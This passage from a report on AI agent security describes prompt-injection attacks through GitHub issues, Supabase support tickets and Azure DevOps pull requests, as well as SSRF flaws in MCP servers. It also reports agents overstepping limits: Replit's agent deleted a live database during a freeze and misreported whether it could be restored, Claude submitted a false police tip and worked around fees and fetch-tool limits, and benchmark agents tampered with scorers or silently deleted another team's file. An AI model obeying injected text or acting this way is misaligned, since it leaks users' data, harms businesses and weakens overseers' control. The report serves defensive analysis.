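Invariant Labs concluded that the GitHub server's code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone. Each call did what it was supposed to do. The agent was allowed to read private repositories and open pull requests because the user was. One proposed remedy was a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would have blocked the attack at the first call to a private repository, but it would also block developers with a good reason to work on two repositories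 at once.

GitHub nevertheless made several changes to its server. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the hosted version would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets, and by default block calls that contained them. GitHub acknowledged that the scan wouldn't stop leaks of other data. It would therefore have missed much of what leaked in the demonstration, such as the salary.

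In December GitHub (2025) went further and made the server remove invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. It also added an optional Lockdown mode, which withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories if their authors lack push access, the right to change the project's code. Lockdown mode addresses the attack in the demonstration much more directly, because a stranger who posts an issue normally lacks push access. However, it also stops the agent from reading the public's bug reports through the tools that the mode covers, and reading such reports was the job the user had given the agent in the demonstration.

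Lockdown mode later turned out to have a confused-deputy flaw of its own. The server needs someone's credentials to look up an author's rights and decide whether the author is trusted. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that a server shared by several users over HTTP kept the first user's credentials and used them for everyone's checks. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that two users can have different views of the same repository, so the server could misjudge an author and pass a stranger's text to the model. If the first user's token expired, the checks failed for all users until someone restarted the server.

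The practical danger was probably small. Docker lists an exploit-prediction score of 0.00139, or about a 0.14% chance of exploitation within 30 days. Still, programmers writing a defence against untrusted text made the kind of authority mistake Hardy described.

### Support tickets and pull requests

Supabase hosts databases, and its MCP server lets an agent query and change them. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis described an attack that began with a customer's support message. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the attack, in which a developer asks Cursor's coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent has the database role service_role, which bypasses row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user can see.

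An attacker writes a support message containing instructions, and the agent reads it along with the other tickets and obeys it. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how the agent then copies private data from the database into a text field that the attacker can see. The attacker doesn't have to get past the row-level rules, which would refuse the attacker's own query, because they don't apply to the agent's query.

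Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that may be malicious, and a way to send data out. The Supabase server supplied all three. So did the GitHub server, which let the agent read the stranger's post and the private repositories and open a public pull request. A business can also create the combination by accident when it connects tools from different companies. The shop's order tool might expose customers' notes and addresses, while another company's mail tool lets the agent send data out.

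Supabase now recommends that developers turn on a read-only mode. The agent then runs its queries as a database user that can't write, and the server disables its tools for changing projects. In the scenario above, this would have stopped the agent from copying private data into the ticket. Developers have to turn it on, though, and an agent that can read private data might still send it out through a tool on another server. Read-only mode also wouldn't suit the shop's refund agent, which has to change records.

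A year later, the company Manifold Security found a similar weakness in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies manage code and projects. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request. When a developer had an agent review the request, the hidden text could lead the agent to use the developer's permissions to access sensitive information without the developer noticing.

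Code review is an especially awkward setting for this because someone with more authority examines work that the project doesn't yet trust, so by design the reader has more access than the writer. The finding also came seven months after GitHub's server began stripping hidden text by default. Stripping it is worthwhile, because a human reviewer can't object to an instruction that the page doesn't display. But instructions in plain view in a support ticket or a GitHub issue can still work if nobody reads them before the agent does.

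### Internal addresses and "protocol pivoting"

An agent's authority can come from network location as well as from a token. An MCP server inside a company's network can often reach systems that outsiders can't. If the server fetches any web address that an agent supplies, anyone who influences the agent can reach those systems through the server. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. It closely resembles the Tymshare incident, with a web address in place of the file name.

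*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that five organisations corrected this mistake in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws.

The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a program that connects agents to databases and other data sources. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the toolbox cleaned up the values that users supplied, but its web client didn't properly control redirects, so a request could be sent on to an address the developers never intended. The flaw has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and protection against domain names that point to a harmless address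 during the check and an internal one afterwards.

The JPMorgan server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, and the other fetched any address it received. The bank introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Mohiuddin, the source of this account, says that JPMorgan's security team confirmed the finding and that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have unresolved findings.

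Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and that teams with no shared code would therefore keep making the same mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but they are weaker evidence of how common the mistake is, because one researcher was looking for it and the list leaves out the servers that didn't have it.

The larger dispute concerns "protocol pivoting", Mohiuddin's name for an attack that crosses from one agent protocol to another. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint dated 24 May, calls it a new attack class. The attack targets systems that use MCP for tools and another protocol, such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), for passing tasks between agents. An attacker gains influence through one protocol, then exploits the trust between agents to reach something available only through the other.

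Suppose the shop had a second agent that handled payments and accepted tasks from the customer-service agent. Text planted in a delivery note might lead the customer-service agent to request a transfer from the payments agent. The payments agent might agree because it trusted the customer-service agent, even though the request originated with whoever planted the text.

None of the corrections described at Google, JPMorgan or Weaviate involves such a chain, because none involves a second agent. Each concerns the addresses a server will contact. Google's own record of its flaw, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), classifies it under CWE-918, the existing entry for server-side request forgery. The October findings therefore support the claim that MCP developers are repeating an old mistake, but don't establish a new class of flaw.

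Any claim of novelty has to rest on the chain between agents, and such claims have become more modest. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June Internet-Draft by Mohiuddin, describes protocol pivoting as a "lateral-movement pattern", using an established term for an intruder's progress from one system to the next. The draft acknowledges related work on pivoting within MCP and claims to cover only the crossing between protocols. Attacks between agents weren't new either. *PECB Insights* magazine describes agent session smuggling, an A2A attack that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team published in October 2025.

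A separate name may help teams that test each protocol on its own and never examine the connection between them. But the payments agent in the shop example has a familiar weakness: it uses its authority to carry out a request without checking whether the requester was entitled to make it. It would do the same if both agents used MCP.

Syed also writes that the MCP specification contains no normative security requirements (rules an implementation must follow). This is wrong, or at least badly overstated, because the ban on token passthrough is one. But the draft's advice on web addresses is sound. Servers should check the final address when they connect, not follow redirects by default, and run under network restrictions that hold even if the check fails.

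### What OAuth leaves open

Correct OAuth largely solves the confused-deputy problem for the proxy and for forwarded tokens, but it would not have stopped the attack in the GitHub demonstration. Suppose the user had approved Claude Desktop by name, and the authorization server had issued a new token for GitHub's MCP server alone, with a scope that covered the user's repositories. The agent's requests to read a private repository and open a public pull request would both pass every check. The token identifies the user, the client and the permitted actions, but neither the token nor the call records that the agent's instructions came from a stranger's post.

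The shop would still benefit from replacing its present token, which covers every customer, with one tied to the logged-in customer. The refund server could then compare that customer with the buyer on the order and reject a request for someone else's refund, regardless of the model's reasoning. In the airline example from Quan and colleagues, the same check would have stopped Alice from adding a bag to Bob's reservation.

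A customer's own token doesn't make every request that uses it acceptable, though. A buyer who asks for a refund one day after a 30-day window closes is still using the right token for the right order. A stranger's text in the customer's order record could also prompt a refund the customer never requested.

Tymshare's first correction would be difficult to apply to a model. It worked because the compiler wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could mark each part with the right authority. A model, however, produces a tool call from everything in its context. It could label each call to show whose request it was serving, but the stranger's text could influence the label as well as the call.

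Capabilities depend less on the model's judgment. An agent that holds a reference only to the public repository can't open a private one, even if it is deceived. The rule of one repository per session has nearly the same effect. The difficulty comes when a task needs both repositories, such as when a developer wants the agent to compare a public bug report with private code. The agent then has to hold both references while it reads text written by a stranger, and whether the private code stays private depends on what else the agent can do with that code.

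## How do agents break business rules when no software has been compromised?

An agent can break a business's rules even when nobody has planted text for it to read and every token and server works as intended. Sometimes it breaks them on its own while trying to finish a task. At other times an ordinary customer talks it into a concession the business never meant to allow. The damage depends largely on what the business lets the agent do.

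### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this weakness excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models, defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition applies regardless of what caused the bad output, including when a model follows a planted instruction or misreads an order without any attacker involved.

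OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, often in combination.

Excessive functionality means the agent has tools its task doesn't require. Suppose the shop takes its refund tool from a payment company's ready-made server, which also offers tools for paying suppliers and changing bank details. The agent then has those tools too, and the model could call them by mistake. OWASP also counts tools that developers tried out and forgot to remove, and open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command when the agent only has to write a file. A mail tool that accepts any address is a mild case, since the shop's agent only needs to email the buyer.

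With excessive permissions, the agent has the right tool, but the tool has more access than it needs. The shop's token, for example, can refund anyone's order. OWASP describes nearly the same mistake in a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's.

An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions without an independent check. If the shop's refund tool pays out $4,000 as soon as the model calls it, just as it would $40, the agent has too much autonomy, even if the shop chose its tools and tokens well.

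The categories overlap, since a refund tool with no upper limit arguably has both too much functionality and too little supervision. The distinction is still useful because each cause suggests a different fix. OWASP's main advice, which covers all of them, is that the refund system should decide whether a refund is allowed instead of leaving that to the model. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but only to reduce the damage.

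What counts as excessive is harder to define for a refund agent than for an agent that summarises email, because a refund agent's job includes paying out money.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent did this during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system, and despite explicit instructions to get human approval first.

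The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it manually. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. That statement is weak evidence of what went wrong, though many readers took it as a confession. A model produces an account of its past actions the same way it produces any other text, and this one had just given a wrong answer about recovery.

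Two of OWASP's causes, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, are clearly present here. The agent was working on development but could delete production data, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said should never have been possible. Lemkin had stated the freeze and the approval rule, but evidently nothing outside the model enforced either when the agent ran the command. Excessive functionality is harder to identify as a cause, since a coding agent often has to change a non-production database.

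Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases and improving its rollback system. Masad also announced a planning mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code. The separation is more dependable than the planning mode because it works even when the model ignores an instruction and doesn't rely on users remembering to switch it on.

### A false tip to the police

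In a more recent case, the agent may not have broken any instruction. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, on the Philadelphia police's site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in and submitted the form, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts.

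According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

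The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was small because of the police site's spam handling, not because of any control on Anthropic's side.

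The clearest cause is excessive autonomy, since the agent could send a statement to a police force without anyone looking at it first. Excessive functionality is arguably another cause, because Anthropic could have let the model practise on copies of web pages, where submitted forms aren't sent to anyone. Excessive permissions played no part. Anyone can use the tip form without logging in, so a narrower token would not have stopped the agent.

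The list of forbidden actions is a common kind of business rule. Its author thought of purchases and passwords but not of a murder inquiry. Most human testers would have stopped at that page anyway, which is probably why nobody wrote a rule for it. The airline similarly had no rule about other people's reservations.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to avoid limits in the web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

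The flaw in the server is an ordinary software fault. The other categories fit business-logic abuse better. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a model that queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. In another case, reported by Fortune, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before that step. Both cases involve excessive autonomy. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations, so it's hard to say whether the agents also had access or tools they didn't need.

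In the URL-shortening cases, Anthropic had restricted what the fetch tool would do, and the model got around the restriction by using an outside service. A business that removes a dangerous tool needs to consider whether the remaining tools can be combined to do the same job.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it can't complete the task as given. Persistence also makes agents useful, since a customer-service agent that gave up whenever a lookup failed would be no good to the shop. The difficulty for developers is getting the model to distinguish an accidental obstacle, such as a page that fails to load, from a deliberate one, such as a fee.

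The review began in July with transcripts of cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs in which a model could reach the internet. Rijo notes that the review gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts examined, so it shows that current models do these things without an attacker, but not how often. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

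People outside the AI companies report similar problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of them, destructive actions in 17.2% and unauthorised access in 6.6%. The model rated about 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe. People rarely post about agents that behaved well, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed in total, so these percentages can't show how often agents misbehave.

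### The shop in Anthropic's office

In the cases so far, no customer was pressing the agent to break a rule. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports the results of an experiment in which many customers did. For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout, and the agent's job was to make a profit.

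The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had an email tool for ordering stock and asking for help with physical tasks, but its emails went only to Andon Labs. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

Using only ordinary messages, customers persuaded the agent to issue numerous discount codes, which others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned whether a 25% staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

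Some losses came from the agent's own mistakes rather than from persuasion. It priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't checked what they cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. The agent did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it didn't treat discounts as something to refuse.

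The published part of the agent's instructions told it to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, but set no limit on discounts. That leaves excessive autonomy as the main cause. Setting prices was part of the agent's job, but each concession took effect without a check on its cost or on how many the agent had already made.

### A manager with the same weaknesses

The shop's second phase tested several controls. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that newer models took over, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Andon Labs and Anthropic gave the agent a system for tracking customers and orders, and its inventory now always showed what it had paid for each item. It could create payment links, which let it collect money before ordering. It still could not pay for purchases itself, so a human had to be involved in each one.

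They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash said that it had to approve all financial decisions and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Each refund or credit gave up the whole sale, while a discount would usually have given up only part of it. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

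If the shop in the earlier examples capped refunds at $100 but let its agent issue store credit freely, a persistent customer would presumably get store credit instead. A limit on the total value the agent can give one customer, in any form, would be harder to get around than separate limits on each type of concession.

Anthropic attributes part of the manager's failure to both agents using the same model. They shared many blind spots, so a request that seemed reasonable to Claudius usually seemed reasonable to Cash. Making Claudius follow procedures worked better. Its new instructions required it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before making an offer on any new product request. Prices went up, quoted waits got longer, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

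It's difficult to say how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and prompts all changed over the same months and the customers were getting tired of asking for deals. Anthropic doesn't present the project as a controlled experiment, and the project's improved profits don't prove that any one control works.

The employees found other weaknesses. One proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. In a vote on what to name the chief executive, someone claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this and eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The project's staff had to restore Cash to the post.

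The agent had no tool to confirm either claim, and it acted on them instead of asking for proof. A refund agent faces the same problem whenever a customer writes that a manager has already approved an exception. Developers can instruct it to disbelieve such messages, but a tool that looks up approved exceptions would work better because the agent could check the claim.

### Scoring an agent against a written policy

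Office pranks can show that an agent can be persuaded, but comparing agents requires repeatable tests. The best-known tests for service work are the τ-bench family, which Yao and colleagues started in 2024 with retail and airline agents.

In each task, a language model plays a customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy, a set of tools and a test database. The retail policy lets the agent cancel only pending orders and restricts where it can send refunds. The airline policy forbids changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket and sets conditions for cancellations. Under both policies, the agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking or an order.

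When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the state that correct handling would have produced and whether the agent gave the customer all the information the task required. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

This scoring is objective and inexpensive, but it doesn't measure rule-breaking directly. An agent that refuses a valid return and one that grants an invalid return both fail, although only the second makes the shop pay money it doesn't owe. An agent that skips the confirmation step can still pass if the customer wanted the change, because the final database is the same.

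Yao and colleagues also wanted to measure consistency, since a business handles the same kind of request thousands of times. Their measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k repeated trials of a task. If each trial is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its chance of handling eight identical requests correctly (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The chance that it gets at least one wrong is therefore about 57%. That figure is more worrying for a shop, because a customer who dislikes the right answer can start a new conversation and ask again.

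The 43% figure is correct only if every task is equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that the agent always passes 80% of the tasks and passes each of the rest half the time. Its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is slightly above 80%, because the failures all come from the same few tasks. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, so testers have to repeat each task rather than raise the average score to the eighth power. Failures concentrated in a few situations are also easier for the shop to find and fix than failures scattered at random.

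Agents have improved greatly since the first results. In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. By November 2025 Anthropic was reporting a success rate of about 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to the original test, and stronger models have come out since. But an average near 90% is roughly the level in the worked example, and pass^8 can't be calculated from the average alone.

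One of that model's failures on the airline tasks shows how hard it can be to define a violation. A customer wanted to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the expected response was a refusal. The agent found that the policy allowed a cabin upgrade, upgraded the ticket, and then changed the flight under the rules for the better cabin. The program scored this as a failure. Anthropic considered it a legitimate way to help the customer, but acknowledged that in other settings a clever workaround could count as gaming the rules.

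Each call complied with the policy as written, so whether the sequence was abuse depends on why the airline had the rule. The agent found a good solution if the airline wanted customers to pay for flexibility, since the customer did pay, but it defeated the rule if the airline wanted those tickets never to change. A human employee could ask a supervisor which was intended, but the scoring program had only the expected final state.

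### Measuring how often agents overstep

The τ-bench tests mostly concern what an agent does for a customer. Other tests measure cheating when no customer is involved. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, averaged over 25 scenarios.

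*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching the goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

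| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because Gray Swan ran each variant only five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be explained by that uncertainty, so a business's choice of model matters. The figures don't show how often agents would break refund rules, though. Deleting another team's file is close to business-logic abuse, but tampering with a test's scorer has no obvious equivalent in a shop. The ranking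 also changes with the type of failure. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's separate test of indirect prompt injection.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 set of multi-step tasks with tools, measures how often models take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from information that happens to be near the task. A refund agent skips verification if it pays before checking the order. Shortcut rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models from four developers.

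Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the 0% result, was also one of the models that ran Anthropic's office shop, and it gave in to the insistent customer in the simulated retail case described earlier. A model that takes no shortcuts when left alone can still give in to a customer who keeps asking, so to learn how its agent will handle refunds, a shop has to test it with difficult customers as well as difficult tasks.

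## How do these attacks fit OWASP's API risk categories?

Many of the failures described so far happened at an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. When the shop's agent issues a refund, the refund server may well call the same payment API as the shop's website. Security teams already use OWASP's API Security Top 10 to classify API weaknesses. If an agent's failure matches one of its categories, the business can probably reuse a known fix.

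### How OWASP makes its lists

Volunteers produce OWASP's lists, and some of them work for companies that sell security products. *BEE-2008 OWASP API Security Top 10* credits the API project to Erez Yalon, Inon Shkedy and Paulo Silva, then at the security company Checkmarx. The project drew on industry surveys, security researchers and bug bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders who report flaws, for its first stable edition in December 2019. The next edition came out on 5 June 2023.

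According to *OWASP API Security Top 10 2023*, its list reflects expert consensus and ranks risks by how easy they are to exploit and detect and how much harm they do. The top risk is therefore not necessarily the one recorded most often. Bug bounty reports are also an uneven sample, because outsiders rarely know a company's refund policy well enough to notice when its API violates that policy.

### The ten categories

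OWASP published the 2023 list more than a year before MCP existed, so matching it to agents takes some judgement.

| Category | Plain meaning | Agent case | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| API1 Broken Object Level Authorization | A caller can reach someone else's record | An airline's agent adds a bag to Bob's reservation for Alice | Close |
| API2 Broken Authentication | The service doesn't reliably establish who is calling | An MCP server accepts a token meant for another service | Close, but a known risk rather than an incident |
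| API3 Broken Object Property Level Authorization | A caller can read or change a field that should be off limits | No clear case | None |
| API4 Unrestricted Resource Consumption | Nothing limits the computing time or money a caller uses | An agent repeats paid model calls without end | Close, but hypothetical |
| API5 Broken Function Level Authorization | A caller can use a function reserved for others | Replit's agent deletes a live database | Partial |
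| API6 Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows | Automated use of a permitted function harms the business | AI agents shop on Amazon | Disputed |
| API7 Server Side Request Forgery | The server fetches an address it should refuse | Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases | Exact |
| API8 Security Misconfiguration | Settings are missing or insecure | A Supabase agent runs with a role that bypasses row-level security | Partial |
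| API9 Improper Inventory Management | The business has no proper record of its APIs and their versions | The SANDWORM_MODE malware adds a rogue MCP server | Partial |
| API10 Unsafe Consumption of APIs | A program trusts data from another service too much | An agent obeys a stranger's post on GitHub | Partial |

### Who is calling, and what they may do

API1 and API5 both concern what a caller is authorized to do. *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a guide from the software company WSO2, pairs API1 with access checks on individual records and API5 with access checks on functions. A customer who gets a shop's agent to refund a stranger's order exploits a missing check on the record, while one who gets it to change a supplier's bank details exploits a missing check on the function.

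Agents make both flaws harder to find. A tester who calls the refund server with the agent's token will see it approve refunds on every order, which is correct because the token covers every order. The tester will find the flaw only by asking which customer the agent was serving. The fix is still the usual one for API1, which is for the server to compare the buyer on the order with a customer whose identity it has verified.

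API5 fits less closely. Replit's agent had the access it needed to delete the database, so no check on the function failed. OWASP's term "excessive permissions" describes the mistake better.

API2 covers authentication, which establishes who the caller is, so token passthrough belongs here. *MCP-38* also places identity spoofing in this category, on the grounds that MCP doesn't require clients and servers to prove their identities to each other.

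### Costs, addresses and forgotten servers

An attacker who wants to run up costs (API4) on an ordinary API usually has to send many requests. With an agent, one message may set off hundreds of paid model calls, so a cap on messages per customer offers little protection. *MCP-38* describes this as a way to exhaust a company's AI budget, though its scenario is an illustration rather than a reported attack. It recommends setting a quota for each user and a time limit on each tool, and suspending the session when the running total of costs passes a set amount.

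API7 needs the least adjustment, because Google's flaw was ordinary server-side request forgery that happened to be in an MCP server.

Inventory (API9) is a problem because developers can start an MCP server in minutes and forget about it. OWASP calls these "shadow" servers and warns that they often run with default passwords or overly permissive settings. *MCP-38* points out that an MCP server gives its list of tools to any client that connects, so an attacker doesn't have to probe it to learn what it can do, as they normally would with other systems. The owner can require a login before the server supplies the list, but won't add one to a server that everyone has forgotten. SANDWORM_MODE is an imperfect example because its server was installed by an attacker, not a careless employee.

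### Permitted requests that add up to harm

API6 comes closest to business-logic abuse. A business flow is a series of requests that completes a business task, such as choosing a product, adding it to a cart and paying. A10 Networks' *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* describes the weakness as an API that offers a legitimate function but whose design doesn't account for the harm an attacker could do by automating it at scale.

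OWASP's examples include buying up a sought-after product to resell it at a higher price (scalping) and flooding a comment system with spam. *API6:2023 Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows*, by the API-security company Wallarm, mentions reserving every seat and artificially triggering a price cut. A Japanese translation of OWASP's entry, *API6:2023 機密性の高いビジネスフローへの制限のないアクセス (Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows)*, rates the weakness as easy to exploit and widespread, with little technical impact. The harm is to the business, for instance when real customers can't buy a product or a game's internal economy inflates.

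Suppose a shop has 500 rare teapots and a reseller uses 500 accounts to buy one each. Every request comes from a logged-in account, includes a real payment and respects the limit of one per customer. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows?* contrasts this kind of abuse with injection and authentication bypass because it stays within permitted boundaries. No check on a single request can catch it. The shop first has to decide that the teapots are worth protecting from bulk buying, which a wholesaler might welcome, and then count purchases across requests.

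The usual defences assume that customers are people. *API 06:2023 — Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* recommends rate limits, restrictions on suspicious devices and network addresses, and checks for non-human patterns such as impossibly quick transactions. A shop can then interrupt those transactions with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. But a customer's shopping agent is also non-human and may also be impossibly quick, even if its owner wants only one item. Speed therefore becomes weaker evidence of abuse as more honest customers use agents. Limits per payment card or delivery address hold up better because they target the bulk buying that resellers depend on, although a determined reseller may have many cards.

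Agents could also make the abuse easier to prepare. OWASP's entry describes attackers working out by hand which parts of an API a flow uses and how they fit together. Current models can read documentation and test requests, so they can presumably do much of this work, though it isn't clear how much resellers have gained from it so far.

When the agent belongs to the shop, a customer may be able to cause the kind of harm API6 describes through conversation alone, without automation. In Anthropic's office shop, for example, each discount code worked as designed, but the shop lost money because there were so many codes and they circulated so freely.

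### Amazon, Perplexity and the checkout

Retailers and AI companies are now in court over who may send an agent through a purchase flow. The best-documented dispute concerns Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in the complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours.

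Much of the case has been about who was using Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, penalises unauthorised access. On 9 March 2026 a district court in California ordered a temporary ban on Comet's purchases. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from the account holders didn't change that. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the order before it took effect.

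On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The judges reasoned that Comet's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The court limited it to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might have claims against its own customers if they are the ones accessing the site.

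Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). It then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), that filing relies on contract law instead of hacking law. A later ruling reopened the anti-hacking question by allowing such claims to go ahead. In *Bloomberg Law*, a notice of 3 December 2026 from the US privacy group EPIC, senior counsel Megan Iorio calls that decision "dangerous". Iorio argues that Congress didn't intend its anti-hacking law to criminalise customers who use a different tool to do what they are already allowed to do.

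Amazon has also blocked an AI agent without waiting for the courts. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's Muse 12 days after launch. Constantin reports that Amazon's complaints include that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

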